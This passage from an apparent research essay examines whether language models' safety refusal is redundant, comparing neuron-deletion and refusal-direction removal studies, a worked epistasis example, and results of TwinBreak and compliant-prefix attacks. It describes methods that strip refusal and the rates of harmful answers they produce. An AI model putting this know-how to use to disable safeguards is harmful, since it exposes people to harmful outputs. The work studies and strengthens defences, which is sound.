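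NeST's success shows that resistance to disguised requests is not evidence that a model encodes refusal redundantly. Huang and colleagues' training reduced the rate of harmful answers to such requests from 38–100% to 0–21%, depending on the model and the disguise. NeST achieved a similar effect by changing only a small group of neurons.

### What success says about the original model

The trained models keep refusing after a kind of deletion that the original models could not withstand. The originals' failure already indicates that they had no adequate backup for the deleted neurons. The training result is evidence that other components can support refusal. Similarly, extra *smyd1a* protects zebrafish that lack *smyd1b*, but the fish do not produce this extra *smyd1a* on their own. The original models likewise contain parts that could support refusal but do not do so enough until training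 changes them.

Even then, the new parts may replace the old ones rather than back them up. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that gradually deletes all the original safety neurons during preference optimization, so that the remaining parts learn to refuse instead. The finished model has no backup for refusal because the original neurons are gone. This is like a lasting gene loss. Ying and colleagues similarly compare it to children whose language processing shifts to the right side of the brain after an early injury to the left.

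The paper reports that identifying neurons once was enough to train the model to keep refusing after later deletions, whereas Gao and colleagues had to keep updating their selection. The training methods differ too much to say why.

### A second pathway or a stronger first one?

The surviving refusals could come from a second pathway, or from the original pathway with a larger margin. Suppose set A contributes 8 to a baseline of −4 and set C contributes 2, so the margin is +6. Deleting A leaves −2, and the model complies. At least four kinds of change would let it refuse without A:

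- Both sets contribute three times as much, so A adds 24 and C adds 6.
- C becomes a second full contributor, so each adds 8.
- Refusal moves to C, which adds 10 while A adds nothing.
- C becomes a backup that still adds 2 normally but 8 when A is missing.

| Model | Intact | Without A | Without C | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +6 | −2 | +4 | −4 |
| Stronger first pathway | +26 | +2 | +20 | −4 |
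| Second pathway | +12 | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| Relocated refusal | +6 | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| Backup | +6 | +4 | +4 | −4 |

All four trained models refuse without A and comply without both sets. Counting refusals would distinguish only the relocated model, which complies without C. The epistasis in the margin distinguishes the backup model, because it is ε = −4 − 4 − 4 + 6 = −6 for that model and zero for the others.

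The first two changes are both additive, so a double knockout of the trained model alone cannot distinguish them. Removing the same components from the original model provides the comparison needed to tell them apart. If training only strengthened the first pathway, A still contributes four times as much as C, as it did before training. If training built a second pathway, C's contribution has grown from 2 to 8 while A's has stayed the same.

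The two sets could still depend on a shared earlier step. If both rely on the same signal of harm, deleting the components that produce it would end refusal through either set. To show that the pathways are separate from start to finish, an experimenter would also have to remove the earlier components that feed each one.

Gao and colleagues' five-round deletion comes closer to this than a single removal does. But they counted harmful answers and never deleted a later set while leaving the first in place, so their results cannot show whether the first set would still be enough by itself, or how much each set contributes.

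They also prove that their training lowers an upper limit on the success of an attack, but the proof does not help here. It assumes that an attacker succeeds by exploiting any one of s available safety neurons, each with probability α, which gives

P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

With α = 0.1 and ten neurons, P is 65%, and putting five of them out of the attacker's reach lowers P to 41%. The proof treats the neurons switched off in training as out of reach, although they are active again in the finished model. The formula also describes the opposite of redundancy, since more safety neurons make the attack easier. If the neurons were redundant, an attacker would have to disable all of them.

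### Removing ten directions together

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) came closest to running the missing experiment, but they used directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a refusal direction in the current model, projected out every direction found so far and trained the model to refuse without them.

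They then removed the ten directions cumulatively from the trained Llama-3-8B. With all ten removed, only 1% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. For comparison, they trained another model with only the newest direction removed in each round, so it could keep relying on the earlier ones. Removing the ten directions found in that model raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Training with one direction removed at a time had produced several directions that affect refusal, but they were not independent enough for the model to keep refusing when all ten were removed.

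Projection erases any signal along the ten directions, however strong, so a stronger signal there cannot explain the 1%. The model must now produce refusal in some other way. However, the same neurons and heads could have learned to write along a new direction, so a new direction does not imply new components. The last five directions were also barely active on harmful requests, so removing them may have had little effect.

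Coalson and Hong also tested whether each direction can cause refusal on its own by adding it while the model read harmless requests. Three of the ten directions made the model refuse more than 90% of these requests. This supports the idea that the model has several routes to refusal, although an added signal may be stronger than the one the model normally produces.

Ordinary training did well when the researchers removed only one direction. This training used examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, with nothing removed from the model. For each trained model, the researchers computed one new refusal direction from average activations and another by optimization, then removed each separately. The table shows the resulting share of harmful answers.

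| Model and direction removed | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training without earlier directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, from averages | 92% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, by optimization | 93% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, from averages | 60% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, by optimization | 44% | 22.5% | 0% |

In Llama, the two kinds of training were about equally effective, so a model that still refuses after one removal is poor evidence that the training method added a backup. In Gemma, training without the earlier directions made a clear difference.

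### Losses the designers did not choose

A model that keeps refusing after losing components resembles a canalized organism, which develops normally despite disturbances. Unlike the organism, whose robustness evolved, the model was trained against removals its designers chose, so researchers have to test whether it also withstands other disturbances.

The protection does extend to some other ways of selecting neurons. Ying and colleagues trained four more models and tested them with TwinBreak, which uses a different selection rule and deletes neurons in five rounds. On one set of harmful requests, between 0% and 6% of the answers were harmful, compared with a published average of 96% for unprotected models. But TwinBreak still deletes MLP neurons, the kind of loss the models were trained for, and Ying and colleagues say their results do not establish robustness to removing directions from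 the residual stream. A direct test of whether protection carries over between types of components would remove attention heads from a model trained to survive the loss of neurons, and neurons from a model trained with head dropout.

Coalson and Hong tested the models with a disturbance that the training had not included. They supplied the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, at most 5.5% of the answers were harmful. In Llama-3-8B, which had kept refusing after all ten of its directions were removed, 83.5% to 87.5% were.
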